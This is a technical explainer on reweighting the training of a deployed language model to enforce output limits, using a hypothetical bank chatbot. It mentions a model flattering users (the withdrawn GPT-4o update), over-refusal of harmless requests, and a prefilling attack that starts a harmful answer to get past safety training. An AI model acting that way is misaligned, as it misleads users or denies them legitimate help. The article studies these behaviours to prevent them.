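# Reweighting the training of a deployed AI model to enforce limits on its outputs

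## What is being changed when a deployed model is retrained to obey an output limit?

A deployed language model sometimes produces answers its developer has ruled out. One remedy is to retrain it with reweighting, which changes how much each part of the training counts. The developer keeps the model's design, and often most of its training data, but changes the relative weight of the behaviours that training encourages and penalises.

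An output constraint, or limit, is a stated bound on what the model may output. The violation rate is the share of relevant requests on which the model breaks that limit, so it depends heavily on which requests count as relevant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 that changed how the model answers people in distress. Only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a violation rate over all messages would have looked tiny however badly the model handled them. On a deliberately hard test set, the share of non-compliant answers in such mental health conversations fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of almost 90%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated that the same update cut the share by 65%.

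In a hypothetical example, a bank forbids its chatbot to give personal investment advice ("move your savings into this fund"), but the chatbot does so on 4% of investment questions. The bank sets a limit of 0.5%, so violations must fall from 400 to 50 or fewer per 10,000 investment questions. It also lets the chatbot refuse at most 2% of ordinary questions. Without that second limit, a chatbot that declined everything would pass. A milder form of the same fault is over-refusal, in which a chatbot declines harmless requests, such as explaining what an index fund is, because they resemble forbidden ones.

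### How training moves a model

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text, and it writes an answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from what the developer wants. For a single token, the usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token in the training example. The loss falls from 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.11 at $p = 0.9$.

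The adjustment happens in gradient steps. At each step the training program works out, for every parameter at once, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each parameter slightly that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. Reweighting changes how much each term of the loss contributes to the gradient. If the developer multiplies one term by three, its contribution triples. The ratios between terms matter most, since tripling all of them would not change the direction of the step.

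Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and then post-train it to behave as an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning the model trains on requests paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss. In reinforcement learning it writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and gradient steps make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's choices between answers, or from an automatic check such as whether a sum is right. Developers who use several signals usually add them up, each with its own weight:

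$$r = w_1 r_{\text{helpful}} + w_2 r_{\text{correct}} + w_3 r_{\text{safe}}$$

A model can learn to score well on an imperfect signal while getting worse in every other way. To prevent this, developers commonly tie it to a reference model, an earlier version of itself, by subtracting a penalty for moving away:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

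The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities of the new model $\pi$ have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference model's. The divergence is zero if the models are identical. Suppose a model can only answer or decline a question. If the reference model declines 10% of the time and the new model declines 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.51.

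A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the reference model. In this form, the penalty is heaviest where the new model favours answers that the reference model almost never gave. Declining to give personal advice may be one of those answers, so the penalty that preserves the chatbot's other abilities may also slow the change the bank wants.

### Two things called "weights"

Engineers often call a model's parameters its "weights", and an "open-weight" model is one whose parameters anyone can download. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a company that makes programming software, uses the word this way when it describes adjusting "all the model weights". A weight can also be a number in the training objective that sets how much something counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) uses this sense when it explains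 that the "set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior" that training produces. From here on, "weight" has only this second meaning, and the numbers inside the model are called parameters.

Training sets the model's parameters, which ship with the model. The developer sets the weights used in training, or a rule for choosing them, and these are not part of the finished model. A finished chatbot, for example, has no setting for investment advice. Changing a weight therefore has no effect on a deployed model until someone trains it again.

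A weight can sit in several places. For supervised training, one formula shows most of them:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \sum_t m_{i,t} \, \ell_{i,t}(\theta) + \lambda V(\theta)$$

The loss on token $t$ of example $i$ is $\ell_{i,t}$. The factor $w_i$ weights the whole example, $m_{i,t}$ weights the single token, and $\lambda$ weights a separate loss term $V$ for violations.

Developers often weight whole groups of examples at once by drawing on some data sources more often than others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, while pre-training their largest Llama 3 model, Meta's engineers increased the share of mathematical data and cut back subsets found to be of lower quality. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a mixture of thirteen data categories in which better sources get more weight and sources of similar quality get similar weight. The bank could likewise draw more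 often on conversations in which the chatbot explains a product without recommending it.

Token weights are easier to overlook. *Enemray* (2026), on a language model for the Arabic variety Hassaniya, describes the common arrangement, in which tokens in the user's request have a weight of zero and only tokens in the assistant's answer count. Its training program adds up the loss over all answer tokens and divides by their total number, so an answer of 400 tokens counts ten times as much as a refusal of 40, though nobody chose that ratio. A bank that added equal numbers of long explanations and short refusals would train mostly on the explanations.

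*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) describes adding a separate, weighted safety loss to the fine-tuning loss as a common way to keep a model safe while it learns something else. If the developer fixes the weight, $\lambda$, before training, the term is a fixed penalty. Other methods adjust $\lambda$ during training, in which case it is called a multiplier. A loss term can also protect general ability. Lambert gives the example of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its developers added a weighted term for predicting ordinary pre-training text because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's results on public language tests.

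In reinforcement learning, the weights on the reward signals serve the same purpose as example weights. The bank could add a signal that penalizes answers containing personal advice, and raise its weight until it outweighs the other signals. Unlike example weights, which apply to text someone has put in the dataset, a reward signal applies to whatever the model writes during training, including phrasings of forbidden advice that no one thought to collect.

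### How strict a limit can be

Limits come in three strengths. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give formal versions for systems that act over many steps. For a single answer with a badness score $c$, they reduce to the following:

| Strength | Condition |
|---|---|
| Met on average | $\mathbb{E}[c] \le \xi$ |
| Met on all but a stated share of requests | $\mathbb{P}(c > \tau) \le \alpha$ |
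| Met on every request | $\mathbb{P}(c \le \tau) = 1$ |

In the first row, the average score must stay under $\xi$. In the second, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of answers may score worse than $\tau$. In the third, no answer may score worse than $\tau$.

If $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, its average is the violation rate, and the first two conditions are equivalent. The bank's 0.5% limit is of this kind. The two conditions can differ when the score is graded. Suppose reviewers rate answers from 0 (harmless) to 10 (ruinous advice) and the bank requires an average of at most 0.1. A chatbot that gives ruinous advice on 1% of questions and harmless answers on the rest would pass.

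This matters even to a developer who only counts violations, because gradient steps cannot work on the count directly. The count jumps from 0 to 1, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smooth substitute. Many other methods train on an average loss, so the bank may state a limit of the second strength but train for one of the first.

Entesari and Fazlyab also measure failure relative to a reference model. An example fails if the new model is noticeably less likely than the old one to give the safe answer. That suits a developer who wants to add a skill without losing good behaviour. It would not suit the bank, because its current chatbot gives advice 4% of the time, and a retrained version could pass by matching it on every question.

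Meeting a limit on every request is a much stricter requirement. Wachi and colleagues connect the strictest versions with uses such as planetary exploration and medical treatment. Training alone can make a forbidden answer very rare, but it normally cannot rule one out, because a language model gives every possible next token some probability above zero.

The strength of a limit also depends on whether violations are counted per answer or per conversation. The chance of at least one violation in a conversation is at most the expected number of violations in it, an inequality Wachi and colleagues use to replace a hard condition with an easier one. If a customer asks ten investment questions, a rate of 0.5% per answer allows up to a 5% chance of receiving forbidden advice at some point. A bank that wanted violations in no more than 0.5% of conversations would need a much lower rate per answer.

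### What changes when people already use the model

Retraining a deployed model changes a version that people already rely on, often to fix faults they have reported. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, presented its V3.1-Terminus model as an update that kept the original's abilities while reducing mixed Chinese and English text and stray characters. Most of its published test scores rose, but a few fell, including the score on a Chinese web-browsing test, which dropped from 49.2 to 45.0.

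In May 2025, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it makes such updates. In the year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning with signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like the answers. Staff test many small changes separately, then combine them in one candidate model, a retrained model not yet approved for release.

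The candidate model goes through automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on sessions with experts, and safety tests that can block a launch. If it looks promising, a small number of users try it in a comparison with the current version. Combining reward signals is delicate because adding one lowers the relative weight of all the others. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Its early assessment was that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have done harm together.

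The developer also has to choose whether to continue training the current model or go back to the base model and repeat post-training with the new weights. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) compared these options by adding mathematics, programming, tool use and safety to a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Overall score | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
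| Starting model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| Continue post-training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 93.1 |
| Repeat post-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 92.8 |
| Repeat post-training and the specialised stage before it | 50.5 | 43.2 | 90.4 |

Continuing to train the existing model worked as well for safety as repeating post-training, but it left the model worse in other areas, such as chat. The experiment taught the model four things at once, so a bank correcting one habit would probably see a smaller gap, though the table doesn't test this. But repeating post-training requires the original data and pipeline, and the developer has to run all of it again for every correction.

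Cursor's practice is close to the other extreme. Jackson and colleagues continue training from the current version of Composer, the company's programming model, using reward signals drawn from users' reactions. They check each new version for significant regressions and can release one about every five hours. The starting point also tends to determine the reference model. A developer who continues training will usually keep the new model close to the deployed one, including its fault, while one who starts over can use the freshly fine-tuned model as the reference.

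There are quicker remedies than retraining:

- Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation, can take effect within hours but leaves the parameters as they were; OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar instruction as a stopgap for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before staff traced its fondness for goblin metaphors to a reward signal.
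- Filtering puts a separate program between the model and the user to block forbidden answers, and it misses whatever that program fails to recognise.
- Rolling back restores an earlier version, which took OpenAI around 24 hours in April 2025 and helps only if the earlier version kept to the limit.

Retraining is slower and changes the tendency itself. It also puts every other answer at some risk, because the same parameters produce them all. What the bank wants can be written in one line, with $v$ for the violation rate on investment questions and $o$ for the refusal rate on ordinary ones:

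$$\text{minimise} \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(\theta) \le 0.005, \;\; o(\theta) \le 0.02$$

Ordinary gradient training cannot use instructions in that form because it minimizes a single number, such as $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_v V + \lambda_o O$, where $V$ and $O$ are smooth losses standing in for the two rates. Neither 0.5% nor 2% appears in that sum. Raising $\lambda_v$ should reduce violations and will probably increase refusals, but the developer learns by how much only after training a candidate model and counting both.

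## How do weights on training examples change what the model learns?

In supervised training, a developer who weights examples minimises an average in which some count more than others:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the usual loss, summed over the tokens of answer $i$. Each example pulls the parameters towards making its own answer more likely, with a strength proportional to its weight.

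Drawing an example more often has the same average effect as raising its weight. Suppose one of the bank's 1,000 training conversations shows the chatbot explaining a fund without recommending it, and the bank wants that conversation to count ten times as much. It can multiply the conversation's loss by ten or draw the conversation ten times as often as any other. Averaged over many gradient steps, the model's updates have the same direction either way.

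The individual steps differ, though. With 64 conversations per step, the multiplied example turns up in about 6% of steps and pulls ten times as hard whenever it does. The oversampled one turns up in about 47% of steps and usually pulls with ordinary strength. If the weights average 1 and $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, the mean squared size of the gradient from a single draw is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2 \;\;\text{(multiplying)} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\|g_i\|^2 \;\;\text{(sampling)}$$

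so heavily weighted examples add more noise when the developer multiplies. Many training programs also shorten unusually long gradient steps, which would trim one tenfold pull but leave ten ordinary ones intact. Neither method adds variety. Ten copies of one conversation still contain only one way of explaining a fund.

The classical choice of weight is the importance weight, the ratio of how often an example should occur to how often it does occur. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out why it works. The actual frequency cancels, leaving the average loss under the wanted frequencies:

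$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{wanted}}(x)}{p_{\text{actual}}(x)}, \qquad \sum_x p_{\text{actual}}(x)\, w(x)\, \ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{wanted}}(x)\, \ell(x)$$

If investment questions make up 1% of the bank's training data and 5% of its real traffic, they get a weight of 5, and everything else gets 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

The ratio is right on average but unstable in small datasets, where a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the loss. Kimura and Hino describe two remedies that improve stability but introduce some bias. One raises the ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that at $\lambda = 0.5$ a weight of 100 becomes 10. The other mixes a share $\lambda$ of the wanted frequency into the denominator, which caps every weight at $1/\lambda$. Neither helps with a kind of example that the dataset lacks, because there are no examples to reweight.

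### How large a weight the bank needs

Suppose the bank retrains its chatbot on logged answers to investment questions, 4% of which contain personal advice. It leaves those answers at a weight of 1 and gives the complying ones a weight of $w$. If the chatbot gives advice with probability $v$, the part of the loss that depends on this choice is

$$-0.04 \log v \;-\; 0.96\,w \log (1 - v)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the violation rate of a model that fits the weighted data exactly:

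$$v = \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.96\,w}$$

At $w = 1$ the model reproduces the 4% violation rate in its data. At $w = 2$ the rate falls to about 2%, and at $w = 8.3$ it reaches the bank's limit of 0.5%. Importance weighting gives the same result, since it assigns complying answers a weight of 0.995/0.96 and violating answers a weight of 0.005/0.04, a ratio of about 8.3. The required weight is roughly inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 0.1% would take a weight of about 42.

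*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses a setting in which this reasoning holds. In a large body of text, the same context can occur many times with different continuations. For linear models with fixed representations of each context, and under certain conditions on the data, gradient descent settles where the difference between two tokens' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. A weight of 8.3 on one continuation therefore raises its score relative to the other's by $\log 8.3$, or about 2.1.

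The calculation assumes that customers ask the kinds of questions that the training data contain, and that the model matches the weighted frequencies without memorising which logged question received which answer. It also assumes that the training program treats all answer tokens alike. If the program averages the loss within each answer first, tokens in short refusals gain extra weight and the effective ratio is no longer 8.3.

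The formula also treats every question as equally likely to draw advice. Suppose all the violations came from a tenth of the questions, on which the chatbot gave advice 40% of the time. A weight of 8.3 would cut the rate on those questions to 7.4%, or 0.74% of all questions, which is still above the limit. If every logged answer about pension transfers gave advice, the bank would have no complying answers on that subject to upweight, and would have to rely on the model generalising from other subjects.

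### Weights of zero and below

Giving an example a weight of zero removes it from the loss, which amounts to filtering it from the data. The bank can reach the same ratio without weights by deleting 352 of every 400 violating answers, since 48 out of 9,648 is also 0.5%. Deleting all 400 would be simpler, but it probably wouldn't bring the rate to zero, as the formula implies it would, because the chatbot starts retraining with the habit already in its parameters, and the remaining examples may not remove it for every kind of question. Developers do use filtering, as OpenAI did with creature words in the goblin case.

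Newer filtering can give single tokens a weight of zero instead of discarding whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to train models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, aiming to teach them biology but not medicine, which was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model still read those tokens, but they did not count toward its loss. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

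The largest model trained with placeholders was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered out, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced the model's ability in biology less, because a document with a few medical sentences could stay in the data. The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

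Earlier studies of toxic text found that models that had seen less of it were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. In Rathi and Radford's work on medicine, however, the filtered models generalised from refusal training better than the unfiltered one.

These results concern pre-training, and Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. A bank that filters only its fine-tuning data shouldn't expect a comparable effect. The bank also only needs to stop its chatbot from telling customers to buy a fund, and the model can retain information about which funds have done well.

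A weight can also become zero by accident. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that sets each question's weight from the model's own sampled answers, and the weight is zero if all of those answers are correct. If the bank used this method with eight samples on a question where the chatbot complies 96% of the time, all eight answers would comply with probability $0.96^8$, or about 72%. Training would therefore usually skip a question that the chatbot sometimes gets wrong. With 100 samples the chance falls below 2%, so a method of this kind needs many samples when the fault is rare.

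A negative weight reverses the pull, so that training makes an answer less likely. This is riskier than it looks. Let $z$ be the score behind an answer's probability, with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Under the ordinary loss, the upward pull on $z$ is $1 - p$, which fades as the model learns the answer. With a weight of $-1$, the loss becomes $\log p$, which has no lower bound. The pull on $z$ still has size $1 - p$, but it now points downwards and grows stronger as the answer disappears:

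| Probability of the answer | Upward pull, weight 1 | Downward pull, weight −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

Training on an example with a positive weight makes its answer more probable, and the push weakens as the probability approaches one. A negative weight makes the answer less probable, and the push continues however improbable the answer becomes. Because the model uses the same parameters for all its answers, this continued pushing can wreck unrelated abilities. The negatively weighted loss term also doesn't favour any particular replacement, so gibberish reduces it as well as a polite explanation would.

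A developer who uses negative weights therefore needs to limit how far those weights push the model, for example with a lower bound on the loss term or a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning partly limits the push already. An answer that scores below average typically gets a negative weight, but only when the model writes it, so the average push weakens as the answer becomes rare.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the negative weight to the reward model instead of the language model. Given a bad answer, the method searches the records of people's choices between answers for those that led the reward model to score it highly. It looks for examples that are close to the bad answer in the reward model's internal representation and whose weighted average reproduces the bad answer there. Further training then makes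 the reward model less likely to agree with those choices.

The language model then trains against the corrected reward model, while a KL penalty keeps it close to its old behaviour on requests it already answered well. Liu and colleagues report that this improved models that had already been through reinforcement learning. They designed the method to handle misleading training data, so it would suit a bank better if its raters had rewarded personal advice than if its data had never covered the subject.

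### Weights on single tokens

Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the answer a weight of 1 (*Probability-Entropy Calibration*, 2026), but equal weights do not change the model's predictions equally across the answer.

The standard evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, models that are now old. On harmful answers, the two versions' output probabilities differed mainly over the first few tokens. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the base model's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" had nearly the same effect as safety training, reducing its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

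The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it. If training drives the first factor to zero, the harmful answer becomes impossible even if the rest would follow with certainty. People who write training examples rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so the later tokens get little correction. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

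A bank that gives refusals more weight in training may mainly teach its chatbot to open with "I can't advise you on that". If a conversation gets past that opening, the chatbot may still give the advice it gave before the reweighting.

Qi and colleagues tried two remedies, and both depend on weights. In one, they wrote 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, and mixed them with ordinary requests:

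$$L = 0.2\,L_{\text{recovery}} + 0.8\,L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The training loss averages the recovery examples separately from the other data, so they carry a fifth of the weight in the loss however few there are. These examples teach the model to refuse even after a response has begun with harmful text. In half of the samples the refusal came at the start, and in the rest it followed between 1 and 100 harmful tokens. After this training, attacks that began the model's response with five harmful tokens succeeded 2.8% of the time, and those that began it with 40 succeeded 4.5% of the time. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

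The other remedy protects an existing refusal habit while the model learns something else. It gives each token a weight that changes during training:

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \left(\dfrac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{\beta_t}}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives the token, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the original model gives it. Every weight starts at 1, because the two models start out identical, and falls as the model in training raises the token's probability. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once the model has doubled a token's probability, the weight is 0.4 at the third position but still 0.97 at the tenth.

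They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on harmless dialogue summaries with and without these weights. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while fine-tuning with the token weights held it to 3.2% with almost no loss in summary quality. The weights reduced performance more on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% with them and 41.7% without. The bank could use such weights when it teaches its chatbot about a new product, but they would hinder training meant to change how answers about investments begin.

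More recent work suppresses later tokens in unsafe answers by changing the order of training examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse answer, in stages. This amounts to giving each pair a weight that changes during training. Between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, the score for how strongly training suppressed each token averaged 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard training. The total over the whole answer was about three times as large on all three models tested.

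Weighting individual tokens can work less well than weighting whole answers. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) compared the two on a small Gemma 2 model, using a method that gives more weight to text the pre-trained model already predicts well. With token weights, the model kept its general abilities no better and struggled to learn the new task, mathematics. The paper's tentative explanation is that the method treats tokens that are uncommon in pre-training text as difficult and gives them less weight, although the new task may depend on them.

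Rathi and Radford had better results with tokens because they used an outside classifier to choose which ones to drop, based on subject. It would be safer for the bank to set token weights using a classifier that marks the sentence containing the recommendation than using the chatbot's own loss.

### How many safety examples to add

A developer can also change the mix by adding examples. The best-known measurements of how many to add come from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, in which Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 unsafe instructions, most paired with refusals, to 20,000 general ones. They fine-tuned two LLaMA models and one Falcon model for four epochs, or passes through the data. Without the additions, 44 of the first 50 answers they checked to malicious instructions were unsafe.

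Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 added examples, 0.5% of the mix. Between 500 and 1,000 examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the mix, were enough to reduce the scores substantially. Scores on three public tests of general ability moved by less than a point at every setting. At 2,000 examples, about 9% of the mix, the smaller LLaMA model showed signs of over-refusal on more than half of 50 harmless requests.

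The form of the examples mattered as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues wrote the same unsafe requests as questions ("How do I break into a house?") and as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Models trained on the questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. Weighting the questions more heavily might not have closed that gap, since it would have repeated wording that failed to generalize to instructions.

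This limits what a developer can learn from the percentages. Bianchi and colleagues added new examples each time, so the share of safety data and its variety rose together. A hundred examples at a weight of ten would make up the same share of the loss as a thousand different examples at a weight of one, but would probably work less well. They also did not establish how the number of safety examples needed changes with the size of the model. The bank could start a trial with 2% to 5%, but Bianchi and colleagues measured average harmfulness and did not try to reach a stated violation rate such as 0.5%.

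### Why a weight can lose its effect

An experiment on image classifiers cast doubt on the assumption, made so far, that a larger weight leads to a different trained model. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs. They tracked the share of new pictures that the network called dogs.

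The weights had a large effect early in training, but it faded, and by the end they had no clear relationship to the share of test pictures labeled as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a given test picture. Models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the starting point did.

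When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, the effect of the weights again faded during training.

The explanation starts from the fact that a large network can usually classify every training example correctly, in which case the data are separable. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier:

1. Let $m_i$ be the margin of example $i$, the amount by which the right answer's score beats the wrong one's. On separable data, some setting of the parameters makes every margin positive.
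2. Multiplying all the parameters by $c$ multiplies every margin by $c$ and lowers the loss on every example at once. Training never has to sacrifice one example for another, and the parameters keep growing.
3. For large margins, the weighted loss on an example is close to $w_i e^{-c m_i}$, which equals $e^{-(c m_i - \log w_i)}$. A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\log 256$, or about 5.5.
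4. That reduction matters when margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they are around 500. As $c$ grows, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss, whatever their weights.
5. Gradient descent thus approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends on where those examples are and not on how much they count.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the last step with whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and the two extra copies do not move the boundary because they are in the same place as the original.

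Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that weights do not change the final boundary of a linear classifier when the data can be separated. Their bound on the distance from that boundary shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Because weights affect how quickly training approaches the boundary, they can still matter a great deal in any run of ordinary length. Xu and colleagues also found that weights help determine the final solution on any part of the data that the classifier cannot separate, because training there has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others.

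Stopping early works because the weights affect what the model learns early in training but lose their effect later. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Under the ordinary loss, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

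They then analysed a simplified model in which one group of classes has $R$ times as many examples as the other. Without weights, the delay between learning the first and last distinctions, divided by the time taken to learn the first, is $\sqrt{R} - 1$. This is about 2.2 for a tenfold imbalance and grows without limit as $R$ increases. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of each class's frequency, the relative delay never exceeds 0.42, and training reaches the same solution either way.

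Regularisation, which discourages extreme solutions, can preserve some of the effect of example weights. An L2 penalty adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, which stops them from growing indefinitely. Margins therefore stay moderate, and a shift of $\log w$ continues to matter. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and doesn't penalise large parameters, did not.

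The effect of a weight can depend on the strength of a penalty that the developer chose for other reasons, and no rule connects the two. For example, a weight of 8.3 may have the intended effect at one penalty strength and half that effect at another.

Wang and colleagues locate the fault in the loss function. The usual loss falls off exponentially as the margin grows, and step 3 of the argument depends on that. They replaced its tail with a power of the margin, so that the loss on a well-classified example is roughly $w_i/(c\,m_i)^{\alpha}$. Comparing two examples gives

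$$\frac{w_1/(c\,m_1)^{\alpha}}{w_2/(c\,m_2)^{\alpha}} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\left(\frac{m_2}{m_1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The scale $c$ has cancelled, so the weights matter however long training continues. Wang and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers and tested it on neural networks. One test used ten cats for every dog in training and equal numbers at the end, so that guessing would score 50%:

| Loss and length of training | No weights | Importance weights | Larger weights |
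|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, trained to the end | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| Usual loss, stopped early | not reported | 62.5% | 61.2% |
| Power-law loss, trained to the end | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |
| Power-law loss, stopped early | not reported | 63.4% | 63.5% |

With the new loss, the weights do affect the model until the end of training. But the usual loss with early stopping came within a point of the best result, and the two were similarly close on a second dataset, of faces. Early stopping is also far easier to add to an existing training program. For a language model, another objection to changing the loss is that a loss with a different tail would generally lead to different probabilities. The usual loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the weighted frequencies in the data, which is how the bank arrived at 8.3.

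### Language models fine-tuned for a few passes

The weights' effect took far longer to fade than a typical fine-tuning run lasts. Developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four epochs, while Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before the most extreme weightings settled. Bianchi and colleagues stopped after four. A weight on the bank's complying answers should therefore have an effect over a few epochs. A KL penalty should help preserve that effect by keeping the new model's probabilities from becoming extreme, though none of these experiments tested this.

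It is less clear whether fine-tuning data count as separable. Thrampoulidis's analysis relies on contexts that recur with different continuations, so no model can predict every continuation with certainty, and the weights determine the balance among them. Short contexts in a huge body of text recur this way, but a customer's question together with the conversation before it may occur only once. A large model could then memorize which logged question received which answer and fit both the violating and the complying answers perfectly.

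Byrd and Lipton tested a similar case by giving 5% of the training pictures the wrong label, so that no sensible rule could separate the classes. The network memorised the exceptions, and weighting again had little effect. The same might happen with the bank's 4% of violating answers, which are scattered among similar questions, if training went on long enough. Model size may add to the problem, since *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites a finding that loss weights affect larger models less.

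These experiments measured only which of a few labels a classifier chose. A chatbot writes hundreds of tokens and samples each one, so even a small remaining probability of giving advice matters. The classifier results give good reason to expect a weight's effect to weaken over many passes, but we can't use them to predict how fast that happens in a chatbot.

Byrd and Lipton found that removing training examples kept working after weighting had failed. When they removed examples of one animal, the network's predictions shifted towards the other and stayed there, even when they weighted the loss to compensate. For the bank, this favours deleting violating answers over outweighing them, since a model cannot memorise an answer that is no longer in the data.

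If the bank prefers to keep those answers and use weights, it can train one copy of the chatbot at $w = 1$ and another at $w = 8.3$, and measure each copy's violation rate on new questions after every pass. If the two rates start to converge, the weight is losing its effect and the bank has trained for too long.

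## How is the weight on a penalty set so that the limit is met?

The simplest way to bring a limit into training is a fixed penalty, where the model trains to maximise performance minus a weight times violations:

$$R(\theta) - \lambda\, v(\theta)$$

Here $R$ is a performance score and $v$ is the violation rate or its smooth substitute. The developer finds $\lambda$ by trial and error, raising it if a training run leaves too many violations and lowering it if the run makes the model needlessly cautious.

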